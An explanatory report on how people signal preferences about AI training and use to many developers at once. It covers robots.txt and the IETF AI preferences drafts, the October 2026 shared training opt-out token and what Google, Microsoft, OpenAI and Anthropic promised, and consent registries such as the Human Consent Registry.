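# Expressing human preferences to many uncoordinated AI systems at once

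## What does it mean to tell many AI systems what you want?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots, image generators and automated assistants come from hundreds of organisations that do not coordinate with one another. Each AI developer, meaning an organisation that trains AI models or offers them to users, has its own settings pages, feedback buttons and terms of service. No central office passes a person's wishes on to all developers, so someone who wants the same thing from every system has to ask each developer separately or find a channel that many developers share.

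Website owners face this problem when they want to keep their pages out of AI training. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on text that crawlers gather from the web. Crawlers are programs that automatically fetch web pages for search, AI training or AI answers. Website owners have long used a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. In September 2024 the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that considers the internet's long-term design, held a workshop on how publishers might refuse AI training, with robots.txt as one candidate. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) describes publishers who had to consult each AI company to learn how to refuse, then keep watching for new companies and new policies. Some participants feared a shortage of training data and others wanted to withhold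 theirs, but they quickly agreed that the situation harmed both sides.

A refusal in robots.txt is a preference signal, a statement in a fixed, machine-readable form of what its author wants AI systems to do or not do. It is also an opt-out, meaning that people must state their refusal because silence counts as permission. If someone wrote a web page before hearing of language models, it has no refusal and so stays open to training.

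### Three kinds of preference

Some preferences are about the use of a person's work, data or identity. A novelist may not want developers to train models on her books, and an actor may not want anyone to copy his voice. A person's preferences may differ between training use, which means using content to build a model, and answer-time use (also called grounding), which means fetching content to answer a particular question. A restaurant owner could sensibly refuse training use but welcome answer-time use, because an answer about where to eat may bring in a customer.

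Preferences about assistance concern how an AI system acts for the person using it. They matter more with AI agents, which take actions for someone, such as buying, booking or negotiating, as well as answering questions. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) sorts what users may want to control into five groups: whether an agent is present at all, what data it collects, what happens to that data afterwards, whether the agent stays once the task is over, and which decisions it makes without asking. The groups on data overlap with preferences about use, since a company that trains on its users' chats is using their data.

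Other preferences concern models' general behaviour towards everybody, such as how frank they are or which requests they refuse. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed open-ended responses in PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences about language models. They found that people who seemed to agree on truthfulness had conflicting ideas of what it is. People openly disagreed about how human-like a model should be and how strict its guardrails should be.

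The practical difference is who else the result affects. A developer can leave one novelist's books out of its training data, or set one user's assistant to ask before paying, and hardly anyone else will notice. But it cannot change how a model treats everyone just to satisfy one person.

### Why there is no single addressee

The most obvious obstacle is the number of developers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models from 2025, 50 of them from the United States and 30 from China, and its chart of the organisations behind them lists 20. OpenAI released 19 of the models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, so letters to a few firms would cover many of the models counted. But the count is based on a hand-picked selection of important models that leaves out most of the world's models.

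Many of the rest are open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and some developers publish them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that anyone can then download the model, modify it and run it on their own computer, and that the developer cannot recall it. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the best-known site for sharing such models, reported more than 2 million public models and 13 million users in 2025. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had 151,448 derivatives there, according to figures quoted by Constellation Research, and people added roughly 180 to 210 more a day in the first seven months of 2026. Even if a campaign persuaded Alibaba to change the next Qwen model, it could not reach everyone who has already copied the last one.

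Agents add another difficulty, because several organisations often share control of a single product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. One of the 30 is Breeze, a tool from the software company HubSpot that lets businesses build their own agents. OpenAI trains the model, HubSpot supplies the software around it, and a business decides what the finished agent does. HubSpot cannot foresee every setting where a business will use the agent, and the business cannot inspect the model. A customer who dislikes how the agent behaves could reasonably complain to any of the three, but each might be unable to fix the problem alone.

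The law does not designate a recipient for these preferences either. Cullen International's *Global trends in copyright and AI* (2026) compared 14 jurisdictions and classed four as explicitly allowing AI training on copyrighted work: the European Union, Japan, Singapore and the United States. Most of the others prohibit it, are debating it or have not addressed it. The rules also differ a good deal among the four. The EU lets rights holders reserve their rights, but in July 2026 it still had no agreed technical standard for doing so in machine-readable form. Japan's exception excludes uses that would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner, according to the legal-news service Mondaq. The US classification looks too definite, since *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that US courts had not settled the question by 5 November 2026. Cullen International found no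 jurisdiction with a fully working, mandatory opt-out, so the same refusal may have legal force against a developer in one country but not against its competitor in another.

### What a shared channel saves

Suppose one million people want to tell each of 50 developers what it may do with their photographs. If every person writes to every developer, they send 1,000,000 × 50 = 50 million messages. With a shared channel, each person makes one statement and each developer connects once, for a total of 1,000,000 + 50 = 1,000,050. In general, *n* people and *m* developers need *n* × *m* messages without a shared channel, and *n* + *m* statements and connections with one.

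How much work a shared channel saves depends on how many people use it. For one person, it takes 51 steps instead of 50, but for a million people it cuts the work almost fiftyfold. It also makes later changes easier. A person who changes their mind corrects one statement instead of sending 50 letters, and adding a 51st developer takes one new connection instead of a million new messages. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes website operators who, without such a channel, keep separate rules for every developer. The shared training opt-out of October 2026 is meant to reduce that work.

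The arithmetic leaves out the developers' choices. A developer has to choose to make each of the 50 connections, and one that declines receives nothing.

Shared channels include registries, protocols and collective bargaining. A registry, such as the Human Consent Registry, is a shared database where people record preferences and AI developers can look them up. A protocol is an agreed format and procedure for exchanging preferences between separate systems. *Position: Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol* (2026) proposes one that would let people keep their own preference profile, choose which AI systems can read parts of it, and withdraw that access later. In collective bargaining, a representative negotiates terms with AI developers for many people together. This reduces the number of conversations, and it gives the group leverage because its members can withhold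 their work or data at the same time.

### Five steps from wish to result

A cheap message is worth little if nobody acts on it. Any channel, whatever its form, has to complete five steps:

1. **State.** A person or community expresses the preference in a form that AI developers can use.
2. **Find.** The AI systems that it concerns can locate it.
3. **Understand.** Its author and all the developers give it the same meaning.
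4. **Follow.** The developers and their systems act on it.
5. **Check.** Someone outside the developer can find out whether that happened.

Technical standards work has concentrated on the early steps. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, has a working group on the subject. Its charter, on the page *AI Preferences (aipref)*, commits the group to a common vocabulary, ways of attaching preferences to content, and a method for reconciling contradictory statements. The charter rules out technical enforcement, auditing of AI training, and registries. Participants in the 2024 workshop had broadly agreed that work should not begin with these.

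The example of an imaginary illustrator shows where the steps get hard. She sells prints from her own website, posts drawings on a social network, and uses two AI assistants for letters and travel. She has a wish of each kind. She wants no developer to train on her drawings. She wants her assistants to ask before spending money and to keep her clients' names private. She also wants image generators to refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist.

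*Stating* the wish about training is fairly easy for someone who knows how. The illustrator can put it in robots.txt and write it into each image file, using a field described in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body. Many creators do not get this far. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, found that low awareness of the tools and little power to deploy them hold creators back. To tell her assistants what she wants, the illustrator has to work through two separate sets of settings. Kochar and colleagues audited 30 AI products in October 2026 and found documentation of the default state for only 40% of the settings and actions, so she may not know what she accepts by leaving a switch alone. Her wish about style has no standard field, but she could write an open letter.

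*Finding* the preference is harder, because drawings get copied to other sites. Her robots.txt covers only her own site, and the social network's administrator controls the file there and may give her no say in it. The field inside the image is copied along with the drawing, but many services strip such data out to shrink the file or protect privacy. What she tells one assistant doesn't reach the others. Davidson, in *On the O’Reilly Radar*, complains that each of three agents would have to relearn what the others have already learned, because everything an agent learns stays with its vendor. An instruction can also get lost within a single task. If the illustrator asks an assistant to book a trip, it may delegate the booking to a travel company's agent, which passes her name and dates, but not her instructions, to a hotel's agent. Kochar and colleagues point out that a user typically knows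 only the first agent in such a chain.

Failures of *understanding* are harder to notice. Nottingham and Krishnan report that many conflicting vocabularies are already in use. One of the formats that IPTC lists can record either permission or refusal to train, so software that only checked whether the format was present could mistake permission for refusal. The names of privacy settings can also mislead. Kochar and colleagues found that Anthropic keeps Claude's "incognito" chats for 30 days, Google keeps Gemini's "temporary" chats for 72 hours, and Perplexity keeps its "incognito" threads for 24 hours. The illustrator might assume that all three are deleted when she closes the window. Some preferences are clear but impossible to apply. If she allowed only non-commercial use, a developer could not honour that inside a general-purpose model, because the model draws on everything it has learned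 for every task. The developer would have to leave her drawings out or build a separate model.

*Following* depends on whether anyone can make developers comply. Kochar and colleagues attribute the failure of two earlier web privacy signals, the Platform for Privacy Preferences and Do Not Track, to a lack of enforcement. Global Privacy Control, a browser signal against the sale and sharing of personal data, is backed by law in California and elsewhere, and compliance is slowly rising. Partial compliance is also a problem. In their demonstration, an agent looked up a phone on eight publishers' websites and attached the user's privacy preference to every request. The publishers that honoured the preference stopped logging the visits, but the AI company's own log of the whole search changed little.

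The illustrator has the least information when *checking* whether AI systems have followed her wishes about her drawings. She may see in her site's records that a crawler visited, but she cannot tell from a finished model whether her pictures helped to train it. Workshop participants gave several reasons for distrusting AI companies, and the one they stressed most was the lack of any way to monitor compliance. Her assistants are not much easier to check, since she sees what they tell her but little of what they pass on. Her wish about her style was the hardest to state but is the easiest to test, because she can ask a public image generator for a picture in that style and see what comes out, though she cannot do this for two million models.

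### When preferences conflict

Even a channel that completed all five steps would not resolve the conflict over her wish about style. A teacher who makes pastiches for an art class wants the opposite, and a single image generator cannot refuse such requests from everyone and still accept the teacher's. Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI systems serve people whose values and preferences differ. Two operations recur across its several forms. Aggregation means combining many people's preferences into one decision, rule or model. Routing means sending a person, request or preference to the model or setting that fits it, instead of merging everyone's preferences.

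Developers already aggregate preferences when they train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards the answers people prefer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that this lets the majority's view absorb those of minorities. Routing avoids that loss, and with many developers it needs no central plan, since people can pick the system that suits them. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) note that researchers often treat alignment as a problem for a single developer, and instead study a market of many developers and many users. The outcome in their model depends heavily on whether a developer can offer different users different behaviour, as a chatbot with accounts and memory can, or must offer everyone the same, as with open-weight models.

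Routing would help the illustrator as a user of assistants, because she could choose one that asks before spending money. It would not keep her style from being imitated. Even if she switched to an image generator that refuses to imitate living artists, anyone who wanted an imitation of her work would use another.

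## Can a website refuse AI training everywhere with one line?

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would read the same refusal of AI training from a website's robots.txt file. Other developers are free to ignore it. Two days later, Sasson (2026) pointed out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were not yet honouring it. The refusal's effect depends partly on these promises and partly on robots.txt, a format much older than AI training.

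### What robots.txt can express

Website operators have used robots.txt since 1994, and the IETF published a formal specification for it, RFC 9309, in September 2022. The file sits at the top level of a website, and a well-behaved crawler reads it before fetching anything else. It consists of groups, each with one or more User-agent lines that name crawlers, followed by Allow and Disallow lines for parts of the site. A crawler looks for the group with its own name. If it finds none, it follows the group marked with an asterisk, and if that is missing too, it may fetch everything. If two lines in a group match the same page, the crawler follows the one with the longer path.

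OpenAI runs one crawler, GPTBot, to gather training material and another, OAI-SearchBot, for search in ChatGPT. A site can therefore turn away the first and admit the second, as in this example from AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), a Japanese guide for site operators:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

This comes close to "show my pages in search, but don't train on them", but only for OpenAI. The operator needs to write separate groups for every other developer's crawlers. A new crawler will follow the asterisk group until the operator learns of it and adds a group for it. Refusing all crawlers in the asterisk group wouldn't solve this, because it would also exclude any search engine without its own group.

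More fundamentally, Allow and Disallow apply only to fetching. RFC 9309 doesn't cover what a crawler's owner does with a page after fetching it with permission. The example works only because OpenAI chose to run separate crawlers for separate purposes. If a company uses the same fetched copy for both search and training, a site can't accept one and refuse the other by naming crawlers.

Google worked around this for its own products in 2023. *An update on web publisher controls* introduced Google-Extended, a name that operators can put in a User-agent line although no crawler uses it. Google's ordinary crawler still fetches the page, and Google then checks the Google-Extended group to see whether its AI models may use the page. The October 2026 proposal applies the same method to many companies at once.

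### The standards effort and its deadlines

The IETF had been working on a more general solution for almost two years by then. According to its record of the AI Preferences working group, the group's charter was approved on 7 January 2025, and the vocabulary and the method of attaching preferences to content were both due by the end of that August. Both were late, and in September 2025 the IETF moved the deadline to August 2026, which the group also missed. The newest vocabulary draft found, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), dates from September 2026 and opens with a warning that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus.

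The draft has three categories of use, each with a short label:

| Label | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| train-ai | Using content to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model | Training models that only do other tasks, such as ranking or classification |
| ai-use | Giving content to a generative AI model as input | Content that the user supplies directly |
| search | Using content in an application that mainly selects items and directs people to them, with a link | Summaries |

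For each category, a site can answer *y* or *n*. If it gives no answer, its preference is "unknown". Keller and Thomson take no position on whether a developer should then assume permission, as in an opt-out system, or refusal. If a developer receives conflicting answers about the same page, the suggested rule is to follow any refusal.

The vocabulary does not oblige anyone to follow the preferences it expresses. In the December 2025 version, Keller and Thomson said that developers might ignore a preference for reasons such as accessibility, research or preservation, with examples such as an archive that wants to make old web pages easier to find. The September 2026 version drops the list and treats when to follow a preference as outside its scope. It also adds a requirement, which the group may still remove, that anyone who distributes a trained model pass on the preferences attached to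 its training material. This would matter most for open-weight models, since people who download and retrain them have no other way of knowing what the original authors wanted.

### Why answer-time use is harder to define

Keller and Thomson's July 2025 draft had a category called "AI Use", but the September 2025 version did not. On 19 August 2026 Keller and Thomson still listed only training and search, and a month later AI use was back.

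Training was the easiest of the three to define because it has a definite result, a change to a model's parameters, and a definition can refer to that result without describing the method. The group still had to decide which models count. In December 2025 the category covered "foundation models", the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and included fine-tuning, which adapts such a model to narrower work. The current draft refers to generative models instead.

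Search caused more trouble, because search engines also train and run AI models to rank pages. If refusing training covered those models too, a site that wanted to stay out of chatbots might rank lower in search results. The draft avoids this by defining search by what the user sees. The result must link to the original, and any excerpt must help the user judge whether the page is relevant. A site that allows this kind of search also allows the processing behind it, including training models used only for it. The search category overrides the other two where they overlap.

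Answer-time use lacks such a clear boundary. For example, a search engine might use a language model to pick out a page with a lasagne recipe, then show the page's title and a link, which counts as search. If the engine puts a three-sentence summary of the recipe above the link, that is AI use. If a cook copies the recipe into a chatbot and asks for a vegetarian version, it is neither, because the user supplied the text. The working group has not decided whether a cook who pastes in only the link, which the chatbot then uses to fetch the page, has "directly" provided the recipe. An AI agent that finds the page by itself and orders the ingredients seems to fall under AI use, though the site's owner may regard it as a visit from a customer.

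More money is also at stake in these cases. A summary can replace a visit to the site, and many sites depend on visits for advertising revenue. Search companies see no firm line between a results page and a chatbot, and they keep launching products that mix the two. Wherever the group draws the line, somebody will therefore object to how it classifies an existing product.

### How the policy token works

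Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a narrower proposal to the IETF on the day of the companies' announcements. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, leaves the grammar of robots.txt exactly as it is. The only new thing is a name, which Kelley calls a policy token. This is the draft's example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

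The User-Agent line normally names a crawler, but here it names a purpose, AI training, as the IETF vocabulary defines it. In the lines below it, Disallow therefore means "please do not train on this", and Allow means "you may train on this". This group does not affect fetching, which the other groups in the file still govern.

A developer checks whether it may train on a page by comparing the page's path with the lines in the group. The line with the longest matching path applies, which is the rule crawlers already use to decide what to fetch. A page at /news/today matches only "/", which covers the whole site, so the developer may not train on it. A page at /press-kit/logo matches both lines, but "/press-kit/" is longer than "/", so the developer may train on it.

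Sasson notes that the asterisk group can never match the policy token. An operator who wrote "User-agent: \*" and "Disallow: /" years ago has asked crawlers to stay away but has not stated a shared preference about training. Older groups for GPTBot or Google-Extended don't state one either, though those companies still follow them. Every site that wants the new refusal has to add it.

The working group already had a way of putting preferences into robots.txt. Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *AI Preference Attachment*, add a new kind of line called Content-Usage, which uses the labels from the vocabulary. In that format, the wish from Kelley's example looks like this:

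```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /press-kit/ train-ai=y
```

Lines in the attachment draft's format can carry any category in the vocabulary, so a site could also state a preference about search or AI use. A server can send the same statement in an HTTP header, the block of technical information sent with a page or file, which lets an operator label a single photograph.

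Kelley's format has two practical advantages. The first is that existing software can already parse it. Google's robots.txt parser discards lines it doesn't recognise, according to Sasson, so Google would have to rewrite the parser before it could read a Content-Usage line. Kelley's format uses an ordinary group with an unfamiliar name, which Google would only have to choose to look up.

The second advantage of the policy token is that a site writes its preference only once. In the attachment draft, a Content-Usage line belongs to a group, and the October 2025 version makes clear that each group applies to a particular set of crawlers. A crawler that finds its own group does not read the asterisk group, so a site with separate groups for 20 crawlers would have to repeat its preference in all 20. With the policy token, however, the site cannot give different answers to different companies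 unless a company offers its own control as well.

The attachment draft's status is uncertain. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless renewed, and *AIPREF Content-Usage*, a page from the website-auditing software company Lumar, listed this one as lapsed in August 2026.

### What the four companies promised

Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, compared the announcements and found the same mechanism in each but no common starting date. The companies also differ in how much they will read into the refusal:

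| Company | Promised start | What the refusal will cover |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training only, with separate settings for AI answers |
| Google | Early 2027 | Training and grounding in Gemini, unless the site has a Google-Extended group |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Training of foundational generative AI |
| Anthropic | No date, but work has started | Training |

The dates had not changed by 28 November, when Phillips reviewed the plans in *One Signal, Three Decisions* (2026) and argued that publishers would still have to manage training, AI answers and search separately.

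OpenAI's plan is the simplest for sites that already have rules. OpenAI writes that it will keep its existing controls alongside the new signal, so a site can refuse training with the policy token and still use OAI-SearchBot to decide whether it appears in ChatGPT's search.

*Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the announcement by John Mueller of Google's search team. If a site refuses training with the token and has no group for Google-Extended, Google will act as if the site had refused Google-Extended. Google-Extended also controls whether Google may use a page for grounding in the Gemini apps and in Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses that build AI products, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. A site that refuses training this way will therefore also drop out of Gemini's grounded answers.

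This is awkward for the restaurant owner who refuses training but wants chatbots to recommend her restaurant. She could add a group that explicitly allows Google-Extended, and Mueller says sites that do this can appear in Gemini's answers. But the same setting also controls training, so she would apparently be agreeing to that too.

Another control covers the AI summaries in Google's search engine. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google announced a test of a switch in Search Console, its dashboard for website owners, that removes a site from AI Overviews and AI Mode. Sites that use it get no visitors from those features, though Google promises not to lower their ordinary search ranking. The switch doesn't affect training, which owners control through Google-Extended, according to Google's help page. The restaurant could therefore refuse training and still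 appear in AI Overviews, even while missing from the Gemini app.

Microsoft separates the uses more cleanly, so the restaurant owner can have exactly what she wants there. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) describes one setting for training, another for grounding, and a "limited grounding" option that lets Microsoft's own AI products use a page but keeps it out of the grounding services Microsoft supplies to others. None of these settings affects a site's ordinary ranking in Bing. Operators will also be able to set the training preference page by page.

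Sites that already restrict AI use through two old instructions in a page's code, NoArchive and NoCache, face a deadline. Microsoft will stop treating these instructions as AI preferences on 1 March 2027. According to Search Engine Journal in February 2026, NoArchive keeps a page out of answers from Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, and NoCache limits Copilot to the page's address, title and a short snippet. From 15 December 2026, eligible sites can set temporary grounding controls in Bing Webmaster Tools, which expire on 30 September 2027.

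An operator who set NoArchive in 2024 and hasn't revisited it since will lose the restriction even if she still wants it. Opt-outs in general have this weakness, because a refusal lasts only as long as the company keeps reading the format it is written in, and the person who refused has to notice any change.

### Is a training refusal the right thing to offer?

The best-informed criticism so far comes from Alissa Cooper, a former chair of the IETF who now directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, points out that the proposal has no formal standing. Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and people submit more than 1,000 a year. The working group had adopted the vocabulary and attachment drafts, meaning its participants roughly agreed to pursue them, but had not yet considered Kelley's. Cooper also observes that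 OpenAI had contributed little to the group's work before announcing its support.

Cooper expects that the token could become the standard in practice despite its lack of standing, if the largest companies support it and websites rewrite their files to include it. The working group would then be debating a format already in use. It could still adopt the token or merge it into the attachment draft, but if it changed the syntax, it would have to ask every site to edit its file again.

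Her second objection is that the token has no counterpart for search. Google and Microsoft together run almost the whole web search market, and Cooper argues that they could have made it simple for a site to declare "search: yes; AI training: no". Sites can already do this in a narrow sense, by letting search crawlers in and refusing training with the token, but they can't use the shared format to ask for search alone. The vocabulary's definition of search excludes summaries, so a search preference would have helped a publisher say that it wants links and excerpts but no AI-written answers. With only the token, that publisher has to rely on separate settings at Google and Microsoft, and on whatever other companies provide.

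This leads to her third point, that the industry has shifted its attention from training to how models use content when they answer questions. The point is strongest for news. A model that finished training last spring has no information about this morning's events, so a chatbot has to fetch today's articles to answer questions about them. A newspaper that refuses training may keep its archive out of future models and still lose readers to chatbot summaries of today's articles. Refusing training is worth more to a novelist or an illustrator, whose work does not date so quickly.

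No direct reply from the companies had turned up by early December, but Google's announcement contains a partial defence. Mueller presents the token as a way to let websites benefit from the IETF's training definition now, while discussion of the other categories continues. That is a fair reason to leave out answer-time use, since the group still disagrees widely about it. It is a weaker reason to leave out search, because Cooper reports that the group had mostly settled that definition, at least provisionally. Microsoft's grounding setting partly addresses Cooper's third point, but only for Microsoft.

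### Other signals in the same file

Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages on behalf of many sites, offered separate choices for all three uses in 2025. Its content signals are lines in robots.txt such as "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no", with a third label, *ai-input*, for answer-time use. Tremante and Romm (2025) submitted the three categories to the IETF group that October in *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals*. The format can express both the restaurant owner's wish and the newspaper's. But like the attachment draft, it depends on a new kind of line, so a parser that discards unfamiliar lines will discard these too. No company committed to reading it in the four October announcements.

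In June 2025, Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of copyright licences, proposed CC signals, which let people who share their work set conditions on AI use rather than only allow or refuse it. They can ask for credit, for a contribution to the material's maintainers or the wider community it comes from, or for the resulting AI system to be open. This suits someone who is happy for AI developers to use a collection of photographs but wants something in return. Another format, Really Simple Licensing, goes further and lets publishers state payment terms.

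Conditions are harder to transmit than refusals. The IETF vocabulary allows extra details after a *y* or *n*, but it assigns them no meaning, and software must ignore any that it does not recognise. If Creative Commons put "no, unless you give credit" into that format, software that did not recognise the condition would read it as "no". The photographer's pictures would then be used less than she was willing to allow, and she would get no credit.

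### The site operator speaks, not the author

Whoever controls a website writes its robots.txt, so none of these signals gives the illustrator a say on her social network. Keller and Thomson write that a preference in the file implies only that it came from a server. The operator may be stating its own wish, passing on somebody else's or combining several, and the developer can't tell which.

A social network can refuse or permit training on behalf of millions of users without asking any of them. Poets who would love to influence future models and illustrators who dread it have equally little say. *AI Preferences Signaling* (Badii, Bailey and Levy, 2025), a draft for the IETF group, raises the wider problem of how such signals affect people other than publishers, including their control over what they contribute online and their access to information.

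An operator may also publicly refuse AI training while privately agreeing to it. Under the vocabulary draft, a contract that permits a use would normally take precedence over a machine-readable refusal. A forum could therefore use the policy token to refuse every developer, then sell its users' posts to one of them. Users who saw the refusal in the file might reasonably think that their posts weren't being used for training.

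The rule that any refusal wins gives some help to authors who want to keep their work out of training. If the illustrator embeds a refusal in her image file and the social network's robots.txt allows training, a developer that reads both should leave her drawing out. But her refusal counts only if it survives the upload and the developer's software supports the method she used to attach it. The poet cannot use the rule to overturn a refusal by the site.

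## Can a person register a preference once for every AI system to look up?

When a fan reposts one of the illustrator's drawings on another site, the copy may not include her refusal of AI training. A registry stores the refusal separately and links it to the drawing or to the illustrator, so a developer that finds a copy anywhere on the web can look up her refusal.

But the developer first has to recognise the drawing. A crawler needs only a site's address to find its robots.txt, whereas a developer using a registry has to work out whose picture, voice or face it has found. The difficulty depends on what the registry records. Email addresses can be checked for an exact match, but two photographs of the same face can differ in every pixel.

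### The Human Consent Registry

RSL Media, a non-profit co-founded by the actor Cate Blanchett, opened the Human Consent Registry on 23 June 2026 and has since renamed itself the Human Consent Foundation. The registry uses the Human Consent Standard, which was still a draft in May. According to heise's *Hollywood heavyweights support new rights standard for AI systems*, the standard extends Really Simple Licensing, a format for websites from the separate RSL Collective, to works and people wherever they appear.

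The Human Consent Foundation's *Protect Human Creativity* describes three settings: "allowed", "allowed with terms" and "prohibited". The terms can be permission, credit, payment or limits on the use. The law firm Venable, in Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026), lists the four categories that the settings apply to:

- **Works:** songs, films, books and art.
- **Identity:** a person's name, image, likeness, voice and movement.
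- **Characters:** fictional characters and their distinctive traits.
- **Marks:** logos, trademarks and the distinctive look of a product.

Only the identity category was available at launch. RSL Media promised the other three soon in *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026), and the foundation's website now describes setting permissions for creative works too. Registration is free, and people have to verify their identity. According to Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches ‘Human Consent Registry’ to Help Protect Your Likeness*, registrants enter their name, profession and a website or social media account, and the registry accepts people in the United States and the European Union. Performers with an agent, manager or guild can have requests sent to their representative.

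An AI system is supposed to check the registry before it takes in protected material or generates something from it. According to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Rsl media human consent standard*, RSL Media co-founder Eckart Walther told The Verge that systems can discover the standard through a website's robots.txt and then check the declaration against the registry. This brings back part of the problem the registry was meant to solve, because a fan's site that reposts a drawing probably won't mention the standard in its robots.txt. A developer would therefore have to search the registry for everything it collects.

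As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public count of registrations and no commitment from any AI developer to check the registry. The foundation's list of supporters has ten people from the film business, the Creative Artists Agency and the Music Artists Coalition. The head of Flawless, a company that makes AI tools for film, praised the registry in the launch announcement but did not promise to use it. Venable predicted in mid-2026 that responsible AI companies would query the registry voluntarily to protect their reputations, but five months after the launch there is little evidence of this.

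### An actor and his lookalike

Suppose an actor wants nobody to synthesise his voice, but is willing to license his likeness for a fee. He may not be able to register this, because voice and likeness both fall under identity, and Gizmodo describes a single consent level for the whole record. He might have to choose "allowed with terms" and ban voice use in the terms. Suppose he manages it, and that an image generator has agreed to check the registry.

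A user then asks the generator for a picture of the actor, by name, advertising a watch. The software searches for the name, and the profession and website in the record help distinguish him from others with the same name. It finds that his likeness is allowed with terms. If the terms are a fixed price and a way to pay, the software could in principle charge the user and make the picture. If he wants to approve each advertisement, it can only refuse and tell the user whom to contact. The ban on voice use doesn't affect a still picture.

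The same request is much harder to check without the actor's name. The user might ask for "a silver-haired sea captain with a scar and a crooked nose", or upload a photograph of the actor and ask for someone similar. With no name to look up, the software would have to compare the finished picture with the faces of everyone in the registry, and the registration details that Gizmodo lists do not include a reference photograph.

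Collecting photographs would create a new difficulty, because comparing faces produces mistakes. Suppose the registry holds one million faces and the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. Each picture of an invented person then needs a million comparisons. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

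Most pictures of people who do not exist would therefore match somebody. If the software made one mistake in 100 million comparisons, only about 1% of these pictures would match, but the stricter test would miss more real lookalikes. Even a correct match may not settle whether the picture is allowed, since a man who resembles the actor may have allowed the use of his own face.

Checking at the moment of generation has one advantage over a training opt-out, because it still helps if the actor changes his mind after a developer has trained its model. The developer can't easily remove his face from what the model has learned, but it can block new pictures of him. This works only while the developer controls the service, because someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer can leave the check out.

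### The NO FAKES Act

The actor's entry has no legal force of its own, so a developer's failure to check the registry gives the actor no new ground to sue. Venable points out that the United States has no federal right of publicity (the right to control the use of one's name and likeness) and that state laws differ widely.

The entry may still help him as evidence. Newman (2026), in *Actor Blanchett urges use of consent registry in EU*, reports that the registry would keep timestamped records that regulators and rights holders could use in disputes. The actor could show that he had set his terms before a company made the picture, but he would still need a law that the company had broken.

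The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give people a federal right over their voice and visual likeness and prohibit unauthorised digital replicas. Platforms that took replicas down after receiving a notice could qualify for protection from liability. A bipartisan group reintroduced the bill in April 2025 and revised it in May 2026. Congress had not passed it when the law firm Venable reviewed it in June, and it will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

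Venable suggests that if the bill became law, a company's failure to check the registry might count as evidence that it knowingly disregarded someone's rights. Checking could likewise help a platform show that it had taken care. Both are predictions about how courts would treat a voluntary registry. The law also might not cover the lookalike, because the 2025 text covered highly realistic replicas that people can readily identify as a particular individual. A picture that merely reminds people of the actor may not meet that standard.

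### Three other registries

Other registries differ in what they record and in who has to consult them:

| Registry | How it identifies an entry | Who has to check it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Consent Registry | By a verified person, with works, characters and marks planned | Nobody | Open since June 2026 |
| Do Not Train | By the web address of an image or site | Nobody, though Stability AI agreed to | In use since 2022 |
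| EU opt-out register | By copyrighted work | Depends on future legislation | Proposed |
| California's DROP | By email address, phone number and similar details | Every registered data broker | Brokers processing requests since August 2026 |

Spawning, a company co-founded by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, built the Do Not Train registry for creators. Artists could search for their pictures in LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion web links to captioned images that developers used to train image generators, and mark the ones they wanted left out. In December 2022, Stability AI agreed to leave registered images out of the training of the third version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. By March 2023 the registry covered about 80 million images. Many came in bulk from platforms such as ArtStation and Shutterstock, so artists did not have to enter them one at a time.

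Web addresses make the lookup simple, because a developer can compare a list of links with the registry's list and delete the matches before downloading anything. But a copy of the same picture at an unregistered address stays on the developer's list, so Spawning's method lacks the main advantage that a registry has over robots.txt. The Human Consent Registry aims to cover every copy, but no developer is known to check it, whereas Spawning had a promise from one.

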